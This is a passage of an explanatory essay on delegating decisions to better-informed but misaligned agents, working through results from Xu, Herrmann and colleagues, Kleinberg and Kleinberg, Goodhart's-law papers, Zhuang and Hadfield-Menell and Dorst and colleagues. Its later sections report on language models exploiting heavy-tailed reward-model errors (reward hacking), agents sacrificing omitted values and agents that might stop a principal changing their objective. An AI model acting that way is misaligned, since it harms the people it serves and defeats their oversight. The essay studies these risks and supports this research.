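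Xu proves that delegating is strictly better than acting on the score alone if and only if one of the worker's two possible probabilities is below the disagreement interval and the other is above it. Here the interval runs from 20 to 50 per cent, so the two probabilities must be more than 30 percentage points apart. A larger disagreement therefore requires better information to justify delegating.

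More information can lower the payoff from delegating only if the principal and the agent would both, without it, choose the option that the principal favours more than the agent does. In this example, that option is to investigate. If the score were 35 per cent, the worker would drop the case without further information, so learning more could only make him investigate more often, which the service would welcome.

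Greater misalignment, by contrast, never raises the payoff from delegating, but it often doesn't lower it. A worker with a threshold of 85 per cent counts a needless investigation as nearly six times as bad as a missed case, while the service counts it as a quarter as bad. With the strong information in the table, he still makes every decision as the service would, at a cost of 3. A perfectly aligned worker with only moderate information would investigate every time, at a cost of 4. So the service should prefer the misaligned worker, as long as he is that well informed. With moderate information, he would never investigate, and the cost would be 24.

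In Xu's model, enough information can make up for any difference in thresholds, because the two sides agree once they are certain. This is not true under the squared-distance rule. Nor is it true in the launch example, where the manager would cancel in the second state even if he were certain of it, and no amount of information could make up for that.

### Keeping the option to decide

The service can protect itself from a moderately informed worker by investigating the case itself. Xu proves that a principal who chooses correctly between acting and delegating after seeing the score is never worse off when the agent becomes better informed. In the example, the service's expected losses would be 4, 4 and 3 as the worker's information improves. But Xu assumes the principal knows how good the agent's information is and where his threshold lies, and she must know both to choose correctly. If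 the service mistook moderate information for strong, it would delegate and expect a loss of 3, when the correct expected loss was 9.

A rule that a person must make every decision would remove this protection. Xu treats Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act as such a rule, but the passage Xu quotes requires only that people can effectively oversee high-risk systems, which they could do without making every decision themselves.

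Even with the option to decide, the service can end up worse off by giving the worker a more accurate score. Suppose a quarter of reports are true cases of maltreatment, and the worker judges 80 per cent of both true and false reports correctly. Without a score, his alarm raises the probability of maltreatment from 25 to 57 per cent, so he investigates only the reports that alarm him. The expected loss is 3.5 per report.

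Now the service introduces an algorithm that sorts reports into two equal groups, with probabilities of 15 and 35 per cent. In the lower group, the worker's alarm raises the probability only to 41 per cent, which is below his threshold, so he never investigates. The expected cost there is 6, and the service can't reduce it by deciding without him. In the higher group, he still acts on his alarm, at an expected cost of 4.1. The average is 5.05, up from 3.5 before the algorithm. If the worker had shared the service's threshold, the cost would have stayed at 3.5.

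Xu's remedy is to make the score less informative about one of the two states. In this example, the algorithm should never give a report a score below 20 per cent, because an alarm could not then raise the probability to the worker's threshold of 50 per cent.

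## When do wider options outweigh misalignment?

Besides knowing more than the investor's friend, her less aligned adviser has more options for placing this year's savings and comes across different problems. These last two advantages need separate calculations, because more options help the investor only if the adviser chooses well among them by her values, whereas better problems can help her even if he chooses badly.

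### Access to different problems

Herrmann and colleagues use an example to show what access to different problems can be worth. Alice and Bob have the same values and the same information. Each comes across one box and opens it if its average content is at least 0. Alice is equally likely to come across any of three boxes, and Bob any of five.

| Box | May hold | Average | What they do | Worth to Alice | Who can come across it |
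|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −6, 3 or 9 | 2 | open | 2 | both |
| 2 | −8, −4 or 12 | 0 | open | 0 | both |
| 3 | −10, 2 or 3 | −1.67 | leave shut | 0 | both |
| 4 | 1, 2, 3 or 4 | 2.5 | open | 2.5 | Bob |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | open | 5 | Bob |

Alice expects a payoff of (2 + 0 + 0) ÷ 3, or about 0.67, if she decides for herself, and (2 + 0 + 0 + 2.5 + 5) ÷ 5 = 1.9 if Bob decides for her. Both figures are recomputed from the paper's table. Bob's wider options are therefore worth about 1.23 to her, and she should accept any fee or loss from misalignment smaller than that.

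Suppose Bob earned a commission on every box he opened, and so opened the third box too. That box comes up one time in five and loses 1.67 on average, so the divergence loss would be 0.33, and Bob would still be worth 1.57 to Alice. If he disliked opening boxes so much that he never opened one, the divergence loss would be the whole 1.9.

Herrmann and colleagues point out that Alice would pay Bob a fixed fee below the margin by which she prefers him. She has to measure that margin in expected payoffs, because the paper's net scores count missed wins twice. Those scores differ by 1.46, but a fee of 1.40 would leave her 0.17 worse off than deciding for herself.

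The margin also depends on how often Bob finds the better boxes. Boxes 4 and 5 are worth 3.75 on average, compared with 0.67 for the other three. If Bob charged a fee of 1, he would need to find the better boxes at least about a third of the time to be worth choosing.

Wider reach can even make a perfectly aligned agent perform worse. If boxes 4 and 5 had the same contents as box 3, Bob would leave them shut and lose nothing, but he would come across the one profitable box less often than Alice does, so his average would be 0.4. Bob can also refuse any box without penalty, but many real problems do not allow that. A company whose automated system has entered a high-stakes negotiation may have to pay to get out of it.

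By Herrmann and colleagues' condition, Alice should delegate even to an agent who wants her to do as badly as possible if his worst option is worth more to her than her own best. For example, if her options are worth 1, 2 and 3 to her, and Bob's are worth 4, 5 and 6, a hostile Bob would choose the 4. His potential value is 6 and the divergence loss is 2, so Alice gets 4, which is more than the 3 she could get alone.

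This condition is hard to meet, because doing nothing is usually an option. With the five boxes, a hostile Bob would leave every profitable box shut and open the third, for an average loss of 0.33. To rely on a hostile agent, Alice needs to know that none of his options can harm her, and she would have to establish this without his help.

### More options in the same problem

Now suppose the friend and the adviser face the same problem, but the friend can choose among 10 funds and the adviser among 50. A simple model gives the adviser's worth to the investor. Each fund has one value to her and another to him, and both know these values when they choose. Across funds, the two values are jointly normal (each follows a bell curve, and they are linked only by a correlation r). The scale for each person runs in standard deviations above or below the average fund. The value of any fund to her is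 then

her value = r × his value + a remainder,

where the remainder averages zero and is independent of his value. When the adviser picks the fund with the highest value to himself, he learns nothing about the remainder, so it still averages zero. Therefore

what she expects = r × the expected highest of n draws from a standard normal distribution.

The adviser's potential value is the expected highest draw, and his divergence loss is (1 − r) times that value. The table gives her expected value for several cases, computed from the formula.

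| Number of options | Perfectly aligned | Correlation 0.7 | Correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.08 | 0.77 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 1.57 | 1.12 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.76 | 1.25 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 2.27 | 1.62 |

If the adviser's values have a correlation of 0.7 with hers, she can expect his pick from 50 funds to be worth 1.57 to her, slightly more than the 1.54 she expects from her friend's pick from 10. At a correlation of 0.5, his pick from 100 funds would be worth only 1.25, and he would need almost 600 funds to match her friend.

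He needs so many because the expected highest draw grows slowly. Going from 10 options to 100 adds 0.97 to it, and going from 100 to 1,000 adds only 0.73. To beat the friend with 10 funds, the adviser needs a correlation above 0.68 if he has 50 funds, 0.61 if he has 100, and 0.47 if he has 1,000. So a large lead in options can make up for a lot of misalignment, but the adviser's correlation matters more than another few dozen funds.

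Extra options never hurt the investor in this model as long as the correlation is positive, but they do when it is negative. At a correlation of −0.5, an adviser with 100 funds would leave her 1.25 below the average fund.

It may seem odd that a correlation of 0.5 stays useful when the adviser is choosing among funds he already likes very much. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, studied this question for any agent that maximises an imperfect measure M of the true goal G. Goodhart's law is the saying that a measure ceases to be a good measure when it becomes a target. They write M = G + ξ, where ξ is the discrepancy. If G and ξ are jointly normal, then for high thresholds m,

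E[G | M > m] ≈ m × (Var(G) + Cov(G, ξ)) ÷ Var(M).

The expected value of the goal therefore keeps rising in proportion to the threshold, while the correlation between G and M among the options above the threshold falls to zero. In the investor's case, she could learn almost nothing from the adviser's ranking of his top few funds about which is best for her, but those funds would still be very good for her on average. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this the benign form of Goodhart's law. They assume that G varies more than ξ, which guarantees a positive correlation between G and M overall, even if G and ξ are related.

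The selection model favors the adviser by assuming that his extra funds come from the same distribution as the rest, and that no fund has an extremely large gap between its value to him and its value to the investor. But it also assumes that the investor has to accept whatever he picks, which counts against him.

### Refusing what the agent proposes

If the investor can refuse a bad fund, she can limit the damage from the adviser's different values. *Delegated Search Approximates Efficient Search* (Kleinberg and Kleinberg, 2018) works out how much protection this gives. One of its examples is a regulator who decides whether to approve a merger. The companies study many ways of structuring it and submit the one they like best. The regulator can judge that proposal, but she doesn't see the alternatives.

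In their main model, the agent examines n candidates, drawn independently from a distribution that the principal knows, and proposes one. The principal can accept or refuse it but can't pay the agent to propose something else. If she refuses, both get 0. Before the agent searches, she announces a minimum value θ and promises to accept any candidate worth at least that much to her. If she sets θ at the median value of the best candidate, so that the best of the n has an even chance of reaching it, she can expect at least half of what she would get by seeing all n candidates and choosing for herself.

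The proof splits her payoff into θ and whatever she gets above θ.

- Half the time, at least one candidate reaches θ. The agent proposes one that does, so she gets at least θ. This contributes θ/2 to her expected payoff.
- For any one candidate, there is at least an even chance that none of the others reaches θ. If this candidate does reach it, the agent then has nothing else to propose. She therefore collects at least half of the expected excess over θ, added up over all the candidates.

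The best candidate is never worth more than θ plus the excesses of all the candidates, so half of that total is at least half of the best candidate's expected value. (If several candidates can be worth exactly θ, she may have to insist on strictly more than θ.)

The argument comes from a result about gambling called a prophet inequality. A gambler sees prizes one at a time and can keep only one, and any prize he passes up is gone for good. A prophet who could foresee all the prizes would take the largest. The gambler can expect at least half of what the prophet gets if he takes the first prize above a suitable threshold. Kleinberg and Kleinberg noticed that an agent does the same thing when he goes down his list of candidates, starting with his favourite, and proposes the first one the principal would accept. The gambler's guarantee holds for any order of prizes, so the principal's guarantee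 holds for any ranking by the agent.

Suppose there are ten candidates whose values to the principal are spread evenly between 0 and 1 (figures computed for this example). The best of them is worth 0.91 on average. If the agent ranks them in exactly the opposite order to hers and she accepts anything, she gets the worst of the ten, worth 0.09 on average. If she uses the median rule instead, she refuses anything below 0.93 and gets 0.48 on average.

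The median rule gives her a guarantee against any ranking, but it is not always her best rule. If the agent's ranking had nothing to do with hers, she would get 0.50 by accepting anything, slightly more than the 0.48 from the median rule. A minimum of 0.75 would give her 0.83 with this agent and 0.78 with the opposed one.

Kleinberg and Kleinberg prove stronger guarantees when the two parties' values are independent and ties have zero probability. The principal can then secure 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent, of the best candidate's expected value by setting a single well-chosen minimum. If she can also see how much the agent gains from a proposal, she can demand more for herself from the proposals he likes most. The guaranteed share is then about 74.5 per cent × (1 − 6/n), where n is the number of candidates the agent examines. This exceeds 63 per cent only if n is at least 40.

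To set the median rule, the principal needs to know n but not what the agent wants. Kleinberg and Kleinberg infer that knowing how much the agent has searched matters more to her than knowing how much he likes his proposal.

The result is said to hold however misaligned the agent is, but it assumes that every candidate is worth at least 0 to both sides, so the agent never prefers a refusal to an acceptance. An agent who would rather see nothing adopted than something that helps the principal could return with no proposal. The principal must also be able to tell what a proposal is worth to her once she sees it. That may be realistic for a regulator reviewing a merger plan, but less so for an investor looking at a complicated fund.

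Where these assumptions hold, the guarantee implies that the principal does at least as well with the less aligned agent as with a perfectly aligned one if the best candidate the less aligned agent can find is worth, on average, at least twice as much as the best one the aligned agent can find. This is true whatever the less aligned agent wants. With values spread evenly between 0 and 1, the condition can't be met if the aligned agent already examines ten candidates. It can easily be met if success is rare. If each compound that a laboratory tests has a 1 per cent chance of curing a disease, ten tests find a cure 10 per cent of the time and a hundred tests find one 63 per cent of the time. A hospital that pays nothing for failures and can recognise a cure should prefer the laboratory that runs a hundred tests, even if that laboratory would rather sell a different cure.

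Kleinberg and Kleinberg also obtain the guarantee of one half when the agent chooses which options to investigate from a known list and pays for each investigation. Bechtel and Dughmi (2020), in *Delegated Stochastic Probing*, extend the approach to a large class of problems in which the agent must test uncertain options, with limits on what he can test. The principal can again secure a fixed share of what she would get by testing the options herself. In a simple version of the problem, they find that a principal can do better by randomising her rule in some cases, but not in the worst case.

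### One option too many

If the principal can't refuse, a single extra option can outweigh all the others. Suppose the adviser's firm launches a fund that pays him an enormous commission but would ruin the investor, with a value to her of −100 on the selection model's scale. The adviser now has 51 funds and always chooses the new one, so her expected value falls from 1.57 to −100. Giving her friend access to the same fund would do no harm, because the friend would never choose it.

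Even a 1 in 2,900 chance that the firm launches the fund is enough to cancel the adviser's lead over the friend, which was only about 0.04. To judge this risk, the investor needs to know the worst option the adviser might come to prefer and how likely he is to get it. She can't learn this from the correlation between her values and his over the 50 existing funds.

### Errors with heavy tails

Many smaller errors can have a similar effect if a few of them are much larger than the rest. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) write the agent's valuation of an option as U = V + X, where V is the option's value to the principal and X is an error. Whether more selection helps the principal depends on how quickly the probability of an error falls as its size increases. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding a high value falls more slowly than any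 exponential curve as that value rises. Financial returns are a standard example. The normal distribution is light-tailed because its extreme values become rare much faster.

Kwa and colleagues consider an agent that picks at random from the options it values above some threshold, and they raise the threshold without limit. They assume that the error X is independent of V, the option's value to the principal. If large errors become rare faster than any exponential and V has no upper limit, the option's expected value to the principal grows without limit. If the errors are heavy-tailed (the precise condition is slightly stronger) and V has a sufficiently lighter tail, that expected value falls back to that of an average option, because almost every extremely high U then comes from a huge error, whose size is unrelated to V.

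Suppose an agent values options exactly as the principal does, except that he overrates one in a hundred. The overrated options are otherwise no different from the rest, but his errors vary so much in size that whenever he overrates any of the available options, he picks the one he overrates most. On the scale of the selection model, I computed that he is worth 1.39 to her with 10 options, 1.53 with 20, 1.36 with 50, 0.92 with 100 and 0.02 with 500. His value to her peaks at a little over 20 options. He never matches a perfectly aligned agent with 10 options, who is worth 1.54, although the two would agree about 99 options in a hundred.

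Even with heavy tails, the agent in this result does no worse than a random choice. It does worse only if the large errors fall on options that are bad for the principal. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct such a case by letting the error depend on the goal. In their example, every option is worth at least 0 to the principal, and 1 on average, but options worth less to her tend to have larger errors. As the agent becomes more selective, the expected value of its choice falls towards the minimum of 0. The fall is faster when the errors have a lighter tail, so she can't predict the harm from the weight of the tail alone. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes a similar progression from useless to harmful selection as the errors' tail becomes heavier relative to the goal's.

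Light tails do not guarantee a good result either, unless the errors are independent of the principal's values. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which V is normal and the agent is exactly right about every option more than one standard deviation from the average. For the ordinary options in between, his error is also normal, with a mean of zero and a variance of 4. The options he likes best are then nearly all ordinary ones that he overrates. Their expected value to the principal tends to 1, not to 0 as Kwa and colleagues say, because he still prefers the better options among the ordinary ones. Their conclusion still holds, because extra options can't raise her expected value without limit, the way they could if the errors were independent.

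Kwa and colleagues' paper is mainly about how developers train language models. Developers often fit a reward model to people's ratings of text, train the language model to score highly on it, and penalise the language model for departing from its original behaviour. If the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, this penalty may not keep the language model away from options that the reward model badly overrates. The language model can earn a very high average reward by very rarely producing a hugely overrated text. The penalty for this can be arbitrarily close to zero, while the model is no more useful than before.

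Kwa and colleagues then tested whether real reward models have heavy tails. They had one open reward model score 16,000 short texts from a chat model, and the scores looked approximately normal. A direct search for high-reward strings of text found none with enough reward to exploit the penalty. This is some evidence of light tails in ordinary use, but the tests covered only two fairly small reward models and measured the total score, because nobody could observe the error separately. Gao, Schulman and Hilton had earlier found that too much training on a reward model makes the results worse. Kwa and colleagues think this is probably because the errors depend on the text's true value, as in the cases where light tails are not enough.

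### What the agent's objective leaves out

An agent can also harm the principal without overrating anything, if it is indifferent to something she values. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives the example of a website that recommends content. Its designers' utility is the sum of advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity, and community well-being. These four compete for limited attention and space, so the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. Because diversity and community well-being are hard to measure, the designers tell the system to maximise only revenue and engagement quality.

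Suppose the four start at invented values of 1, 5, 5 and 7, in that order, for a total of 18, and none can fall below 0. The system can reach 5, 5, 5 and 5 by moving some resources from well-being to revenue. That total of 20 is the best possible result for the designers. But the system can still increase revenue and engagement by reducing the other two. If it has the means to continue, it stops at about 7.1, 7.1, 0 and 0, for a total of 14.1. The designers therefore gain from a system with limited power to rearrange the site and lose from one with more power, though both have the same objective.

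Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this can become arbitrarily bad. In their model, the principal's utility rises with every attribute of the world that she cares about, but the agent's objective includes only some of them. Raising one attribute uses up resources that could support another. Take any level of utility, however low. If the agent keeps optimising, the principal eventually ends up at or below that level, under two conditions:

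- If anyone pushes the world far enough in any direction, it becomes either impossible or bad for her. This holds, roughly, if each attribute brings her less and less benefit for the resources it uses.
- At least one of the attributes that the objective leaves out can fall far enough to do that much damage.

This happens because the agent can improve on even the state it likes best among those that keep the principal above the chosen level. Taking a little more from an omitted attribute frees resources to raise one that the agent cares about. The agent prefers the result, so it won't keep the principal above that level. The proof doesn't depend on how the agent optimises, but it assumes that the agent eventually gets as much of its own objective as the world allows. The proof also needs the second condition. On the website, nothing can fall below 0, so the loss stops at 14.1.

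In the selection model, the principal's remainder was unrelated to what the agent wanted, but here the agent gets more of what it wants by taking away something she values. She might measure a strong positive correlation between their values over small changes to the site, but it would be a poor guide to the changes a more powerful system could make.

Even a small error in an agent's objective can leave the principal with nothing. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an agent that can reach a goal worth M, but must then spend a very long time in a state worth nothing. It can instead stay in a state that gives it the means to reach the goal but is itself worth nothing to the principal. If the agent's objective wrongly values each moment in that state at M/20, the agent does better by that objective if it stays there permanently than if it reaches the goal now and then,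 so it never reaches the goal.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider two remedies. In the first, the principal forbids the agent to change anything its objective leaves out. On the website, diversity and well-being would stay at 5 and 7, and the system could only balance revenue against engagement. The total would rise from 18 to 19.2. Every gain by the agent's measure would also be a gain for the principal, but she would give up the improvement to 20, which required lowering well-being. The remedy is also hard to apply, because nobody has written down the long list of things the agent must leave alone.

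Alternatively, she can keep changing the objective. She tells the agent to pursue whatever currently brings her the most benefit for the resources it uses, and gives it a new objective before that stops being true. On the website, she would start with revenue, which is low and therefore takes few resources to raise. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this improves her utility at each step if the agent wastes no resources and changes the world slowly enough for her to react. If it might waste resources, the only safe choice in the worst case is to switch it off at once. The agent's options also must not include stopping her from changing the objective.

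A more recent result supports limiting what the agent can do. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves, in its model, that a sufficiently capable agent will bring about a catastrophe unless its objective contains an astronomical amount of information about what people want. But however little information is available, there is some objective with which a sufficiently constrained agent does better than the status quo. The paper calls this "Goldilocks' Law". The constraint keeps the agent's behaviour close to a random choice among a given set of policies. The result shows that a useful limit exists for some objective, but a principal who already has a particular agent still has to find out where its extra options stop helping her.

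## Why does trusting an agent with every decision demand near-perfect alignment?

In the comparisons so far, the principal knew which problem the agent would face, or how likely each of several problems was. Someone who signs a general power of attorney knows neither. To be safe whatever comes up, she would need universal delegation, which means doing at least as well by delegating as by deciding herself in every problem in some class. Gains in some problems can't offset a loss in another, so a single problem in which the agent does worse than she would rules it out.

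### When the agent shares her values

*Deference Done Better* (Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues, 2021) shows what delegating every decision requires if the agent wants exactly what the principal wants. The principal "values" the agent if, in every decision problem (any finite list of options), she expects the agent's choice to be at least as good as any option she could pick herself.

This turns out to be equivalent to a condition on her beliefs, which they call total trust. Whenever she learns that the agent expects a quantity to be at least t, she must expect it to be at least t too:

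E_π[X | E(X) ≥ t] ≥ t, for every quantity X and every number t.

E_π is the principal's expectation, and E(X) is the agent's estimate of a quantity X. The principal doesn't know this estimate in advance. A quantity is anything that has a numerical value in each state, such as tomorrow's rainfall or the payoff from a bet.

One half of the proof shows how to construct a problem in which delegating goes wrong. Suppose total trust fails for some X. For example, the principal would expect only 7 from X on learning that the agent expects at least 10. Let the agent choose between X and a sure payment slightly below 10 but above any estimate under 10 that the agent might have. The agent picks X exactly when it expects at least 10 from it, and in those cases the principal expects only 7, so she would do better to take the sure payment every time.

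For the other half, suppose she totally trusts the agent, and yet in some problem one option is better for her than delegating. Consider how much each option would pay over and above whatever the agent chooses. The agent can have an opinion about this too, since it may be unsure what it will choose. Find the option and the state for which its estimate of this surplus is highest, and call that estimate t. It must be above zero, or total trust would imply that no option was better than delegating. But the agent gives so high an estimate only to the option it likes best. That is the option it chooses, so the real surplus is zero. On learning that the agent's estimate is at least t, the principal would therefore expect 0, which contradicts total trust. (An appendix to the paper deals with ties.)

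The opening example with two equally likely states illustrates total trust. The agent gives the first state a probability of 0.8 if it is the true one and 0.1 if the second is. Let X be 10 in the first state and 0 in the second. The agent's estimate of X is then 8 or 1, and the principal's own is 5. If she learns that the agent's estimate is at least 1, she learns nothing new and still expects 5. If she learns that it is at least 8, she knows the first state is the true one and expects 10. In both cases, she expects at least as much as the threshold.

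With two states, this works for every quantity if the principal's probability for the first state lies between the two probabilities the agent might give it, and the agent gives the higher one when that state is true. Here her 0.5 lies between the agent's 0.1 and 0.8. If she had thought the first state only 5 per cent likely, she could not have totally trusted the same agent. It would always pay 0.08 for a ticket worth 1 in the first state, and she would expect to lose 0.03.

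### Trusting without copying

A more familiar way to trust an expert, which philosophers call Reflection, is to adopt its credences, the probabilities it assigns, as one's own. On hearing that the forecaster gives rain a 70 per cent chance, the principal does too. Total trust is a weaker condition. In the two-state example, the principal would let the agent make any decision, but on hearing that it gives the first state a probability of 0.8, she becomes certain of that state instead of adopting the agent's probability.

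Dorst and colleagues wanted a weaker condition than Reflection because some experts are unsure of their own opinions. The agent in the example is unsure of its own, since in the first state it gives a probability of 0.2 to the second, where its opinions would be different. Nobody can satisfy Reflection towards such an agent, because anyone who has learned its opinions knows for certain what they are, while the agent does not. If the agent is certain of its own opinions, however, the weaker condition is equivalent to Reflection, so the principal should hand over every decision only if she would adopt the agent's credences exactly.

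Under a popular repair of Reflection, she should adopt the credences the agent would have if it learned its own opinions. This condition is too weak. Suppose the agent gives 0.8 to whichever of the two states is false. If it learned its own opinions, it would work out the true state, so the repaired condition holds. Without learning them, though, the agent would lose every even bet on the state.

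Trusting the agent's probabilities is not enough either. Dorst had conjectured that it was, if the trust included conditional probabilities, but the joint paper gives a counterexample. The principal gives three states probabilities of 0.17, 0.56 and 0.27, and a gamble pays 29, −3 and −13 in them respectively. Whenever she learns that the agent gives an event at least a certain probability, she gives it at least that probability too. But the agent expects to gain at least 0.3 from the gamble in every state, so it always accepts, and she expects to lose 0.26. Total trust rules this out because it covers estimates of payoffs as well as probabilities of events.

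A good score on one measure of accuracy is also not enough to justify trusting an agent with every decision. Dorst and colleagues prove that the principal totally trusts an agent about a quantity if and only if she expects its estimate to be more accurate than hers on every reasonable measure (roughly, every measure by which people expect their own estimates to do best). In a simplified version of one of their examples, a machine has a fault with probability 0.2. The agent recognises every fault, but it gives a sound machine a 0.4 probability of being faulty. Its average squared error is 0.128, against 0.16 for a principal who sticks to 0.2. But the agent would always pay 0.3 for a warranty worth 1 if there is a fault, and the principal would expect to lose 0.1 by letting it do so. *A global accuracy characterisation of trust* (2023) notes that the theorem covers one quantity at a time, and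 looks for measures that sum up the accuracy of all an agent's estimates together.

### When its values may differ

So an agent that shares the principal's values can earn universal delegation by being well informed. Herrmann and colleagues ask what universal delegation requires when the agent's utilities may differ from the principal's, and the principal may be unsure what the agent's utilities are.

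They group the states by what the agent believes and wants in them. For any state ω, the set [ω] contains all the states in which the agent has the same beliefs and the same utilities as in ω. Call this its profile. According to their theorem, the principal values the agent if and only if, for any two available acts a and b and every state ω,

if E_π[u(a) | [ω]] > E_π[u(b) | [ω]], then E_ω[V_ω(a)] > E_ω[V_ω(b)].

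Here u is the principal's utility function, and V_ω and E_ω are the agent's utility function and expectation in state ω. In words, if the principal would prefer a to b after learning exactly what the agent believes and wants, the agent must also prefer a to b. It follows that if the agent thinks one event more probable than another, the principal, once she knows what it believes and wants, must think the first at least as probable as the second.

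The theorem needs four assumptions:

- **Clarity.** The agent is certain of its own beliefs and utilities.
- **Richness.** Acts can be spliced. Given any two acts and any event, there is a third act that has the results of the first if the event happens and those of the second if it doesn't.
- **Stochastic choice.** An agent that is indifferent between two acts might pick either.
- **Constant acts.** There are two consequences, one of which the principal prefers, and for each there is an act that guarantees it.

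Leaving ties aside, the condition is sufficient because, for each profile, the agent picks an act the principal would have picked if she had known the profile. Free information of that kind can't make her worse off.

To see why it is necessary, suppose there is one disagreement. Given some profile that the agent might have, the principal would prefer a and the agent would choose b. Richness supplies two new acts, a* and b*. If the agent has this profile, they lead to the same results as a and b. If it has any other profile, both lead to the results of some third act. Now offer the agent only a* and b*. Under every other profile its choice makes no difference. Under this one it picks b*, because it knows its own profile and so is simply comparing a with b. The principal would do better to take a* herself. By delegating she loses

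probability of the profile × (her value for a − her value for b, given the profile).

Stochastic choice takes care of the case in which the agent is merely indifferent, since it might then pick b.

Suppose the investor thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that her adviser is keen enough on commission to sell her a fund worth 500 pounds less to her than another he could offer. In this setup, delegating costs her 5 pounds on average, with no offsetting benefit. She compares the funds as she would if she had already learned the adviser's beliefs, so the comparison already accounts for his knowledge of markets. His choice can then differ from the best one for her only because his values differ from hers or he misreads his evidence.

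The agent's mistakes about probability and its differing values also cannot cancel each other out, although they partly did for the pessimistic adviser who earned commission on shares. The acts include bets that pay the same prize on different events. The agent's preference between two such bets depends only on which event it thinks is more probable, so these bets expose its mistakes about probability whatever its values are.

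### An agent the second theorem leaves out

The second theorem does not simply extend the first. In the two-state example, the principal should trust the agent with every decision, even though the agent fails the second theorem's condition. The agent also violates clarity, because it isn't certain of its own beliefs.

Suppose act A yields 1 in the first state and −10 in the second, while act B yields 0 in both. In the first state, the agent still gives the second state a probability of 0.2, so it expects −1.2 from act A and prefers act B. If the principal learned that the agent had these beliefs, she would know that the first state was the true one and prefer act A.

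But this disagreement can't be turned into a problem in which delegating loses. Splicing would make both acts yield 0 in the second state, leaving a choice between 1 and 0 in the first, and the agent would then choose as she would. It disagreed with her because of the −10, which splicing removes. With clarity, an agent gives no weight to states outside its profile, so any disagreement remains after splicing.

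The only agents covered by both theorems are those that share the principal's values and are certain of their own beliefs. Neither theorem covers agents that are uncertain of their beliefs and have different values from the principal.

### How near is near-perfect?

Herrmann and colleagues summarize their theorem as a requirement of near-perfect alignment, and suggest that it helps explain why full automation might be inadvisable even for capable AI systems. Whether that summary is fair depends on which acts are in the class.

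The theorem depends heavily on richness, which puts acts into the class whose results depend on what the agent itself believes and wants, such as "sell the house if my attorney secretly wants it for his cousin, and otherwise let it". Few real decisions offer spliced acts like this. An attorney can usually just sell the house or let it. If the class contains no spliced acts, an agent that would choose badly under one profile can make up for it in the same problem by choosing well under another, and the principal may be right to delegate the whole class. The theorem is therefore a better argument against giving an agent unlimited authority than against giving it authority over, say, all of a company's purchasing.

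How closely the agent must be aligned also depends on the range of consequences. The theorem assumes only that there are two consequences, each of which some act can guarantee. If those were the only consequences, the principal could trust even a wildly underconfident agent with every decision, as long as it preferred the same consequence as the principal and ranked events correctly by probability.

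The demand becomes stricter when there are more possible consequences. Suppose Alice values money in proportion to its amount, Bob values each sum at its square root, and the choice is between $100 for sure and a fair coin toss for $225 or nothing. Alice prefers the toss, which is worth $112.50 to her. Bob prefers the $100, which he values at 10, to the toss, which he values at 7.5. One such gamble is enough to rule out universal delegation. If the class of decisions contained gambles at all odds and for sums of every size, universal delegation would require, if anything, more than near-perfect alignment. Bob's utilities would have to match Alice's in everything but the choice of zero and unit, and his probabilities would have to equal the ones she would have if she knew his profile.

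The test would be much easier for an agent that always knew the exact consequences of each act, because it would only have to rank those consequences as the principal does. Bob and Xu's social worker would pass, but the adviser on commission would still fail.

Both theorems also assume that the agent maximises expected utility. Herrmann and colleagues concede that systems built from neural networks may not do this. They argue that this strengthens their case, because if sufficient alignment is hard to reach with a rational agent whose reasoning is visible, it should be harder with an opaque one. That argument is plausible, but the theorem doesn't prove it.

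### Every decision of one kind

People rarely delegate every decision. Dorst and colleagues point out that we trust a weather forecaster about tomorrow's weather, but not about whether to throw out last week's bananas. Narrowing the class of decisions can change whether an agent should be trusted.

Herrmann and colleagues give an example in which the principal will face a bet that costs x and pays 1 if it rains. She thinks rain is 50 per cent likely. A forecaster who shares her values will put the chance of rain at either 60 or 40 per cent, and she considers him badly underconfident. She would be certain of rain if she knew his figure was 60, and certain of a dry day if she knew it was 40. The table, calculated from these numbers, shows what she can expect at each price.

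| Price x | What the forecaster does | If she delegates | If she decides herself |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 0.4 | always accepts | 0.5 − x | 0.5 − x |
| 0.4 to 0.5 | accepts only if it will rain | 0.5 × (1 − x) | 0.5 − x |
| 0.5 to 0.6 | accepts only if it will rain | 0.5 × (1 − x) | 0 |
| above 0.6 | never accepts | 0 | 0 |

At a price of 0.5, delegating is worth 0.25 to her and deciding herself is worth nothing. If the price is below 0.4 or above 0.6, it makes no difference who decides. So she can let the forecaster decide even before she knows the price.

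She would still overrule him sometimes. If she heard that his figure was 60 per cent, she would take the bet at a price of 0.9 for a certain gain of 0.1, while he would refuse it. The proof of the second theorem depends on this sort of disagreement, but no bet in this class isolates it. A bet on rain at a price of 0.9 that lapses unless the forecaster's figure is 60 per cent would isolate it. He would refuse this bet, while she would expect to gain 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 by accepting. If this one bet is added, she can no longer delegate the whole class to him.

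A forecaster can be somewhat overconfident, too. In an example equivalent to one from Dorst and colleagues, a forecaster is certain of rain a quarter of the time and certain of a dry day another quarter, and is always right when certain. The other half of the time he gives rain a 60 per cent chance, and it rains on only half of those days. The principal should still let him decide on every bet on rain. At a price of 0.55, she would refuse the bet on her own, and he earns her 0.0875 on average. His 60 per cent forecast could be as high as two thirds before she would do better deciding alone at some price (calculated from the example's numbers). In general, Dorst and colleagues prove that a principal who is willing to delegate every decision about one question must totally trust the agent on that question. They conjecture that total trust on a question is also enough.

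The forecasters in these examples share her values, but with the same bets she can also safely trust an agent whose values differ somewhat from hers. Suppose an agent always knows whether it will rain, and values accepting a bet at k less than she does, perhaps because of the paperwork. If k is 0.3, the agent accepts when it is going to rain and the price x is below 0.7. Trusting it is worth 0.5 × (1 − x) to her at prices up to 0.7 and nothing at higher prices, which is always at least as much as she could get alone. The same holds for any k up to 0.5, half of what the bet pays, and for an agent that earns a commission of up to 0.5 on each bet it accepts. If the class contained every problem, no k above zero would be small enough, because the agent would turn down a sure gain of k/2 or, if it earned a commission of k, accept a sure loss of k/2.

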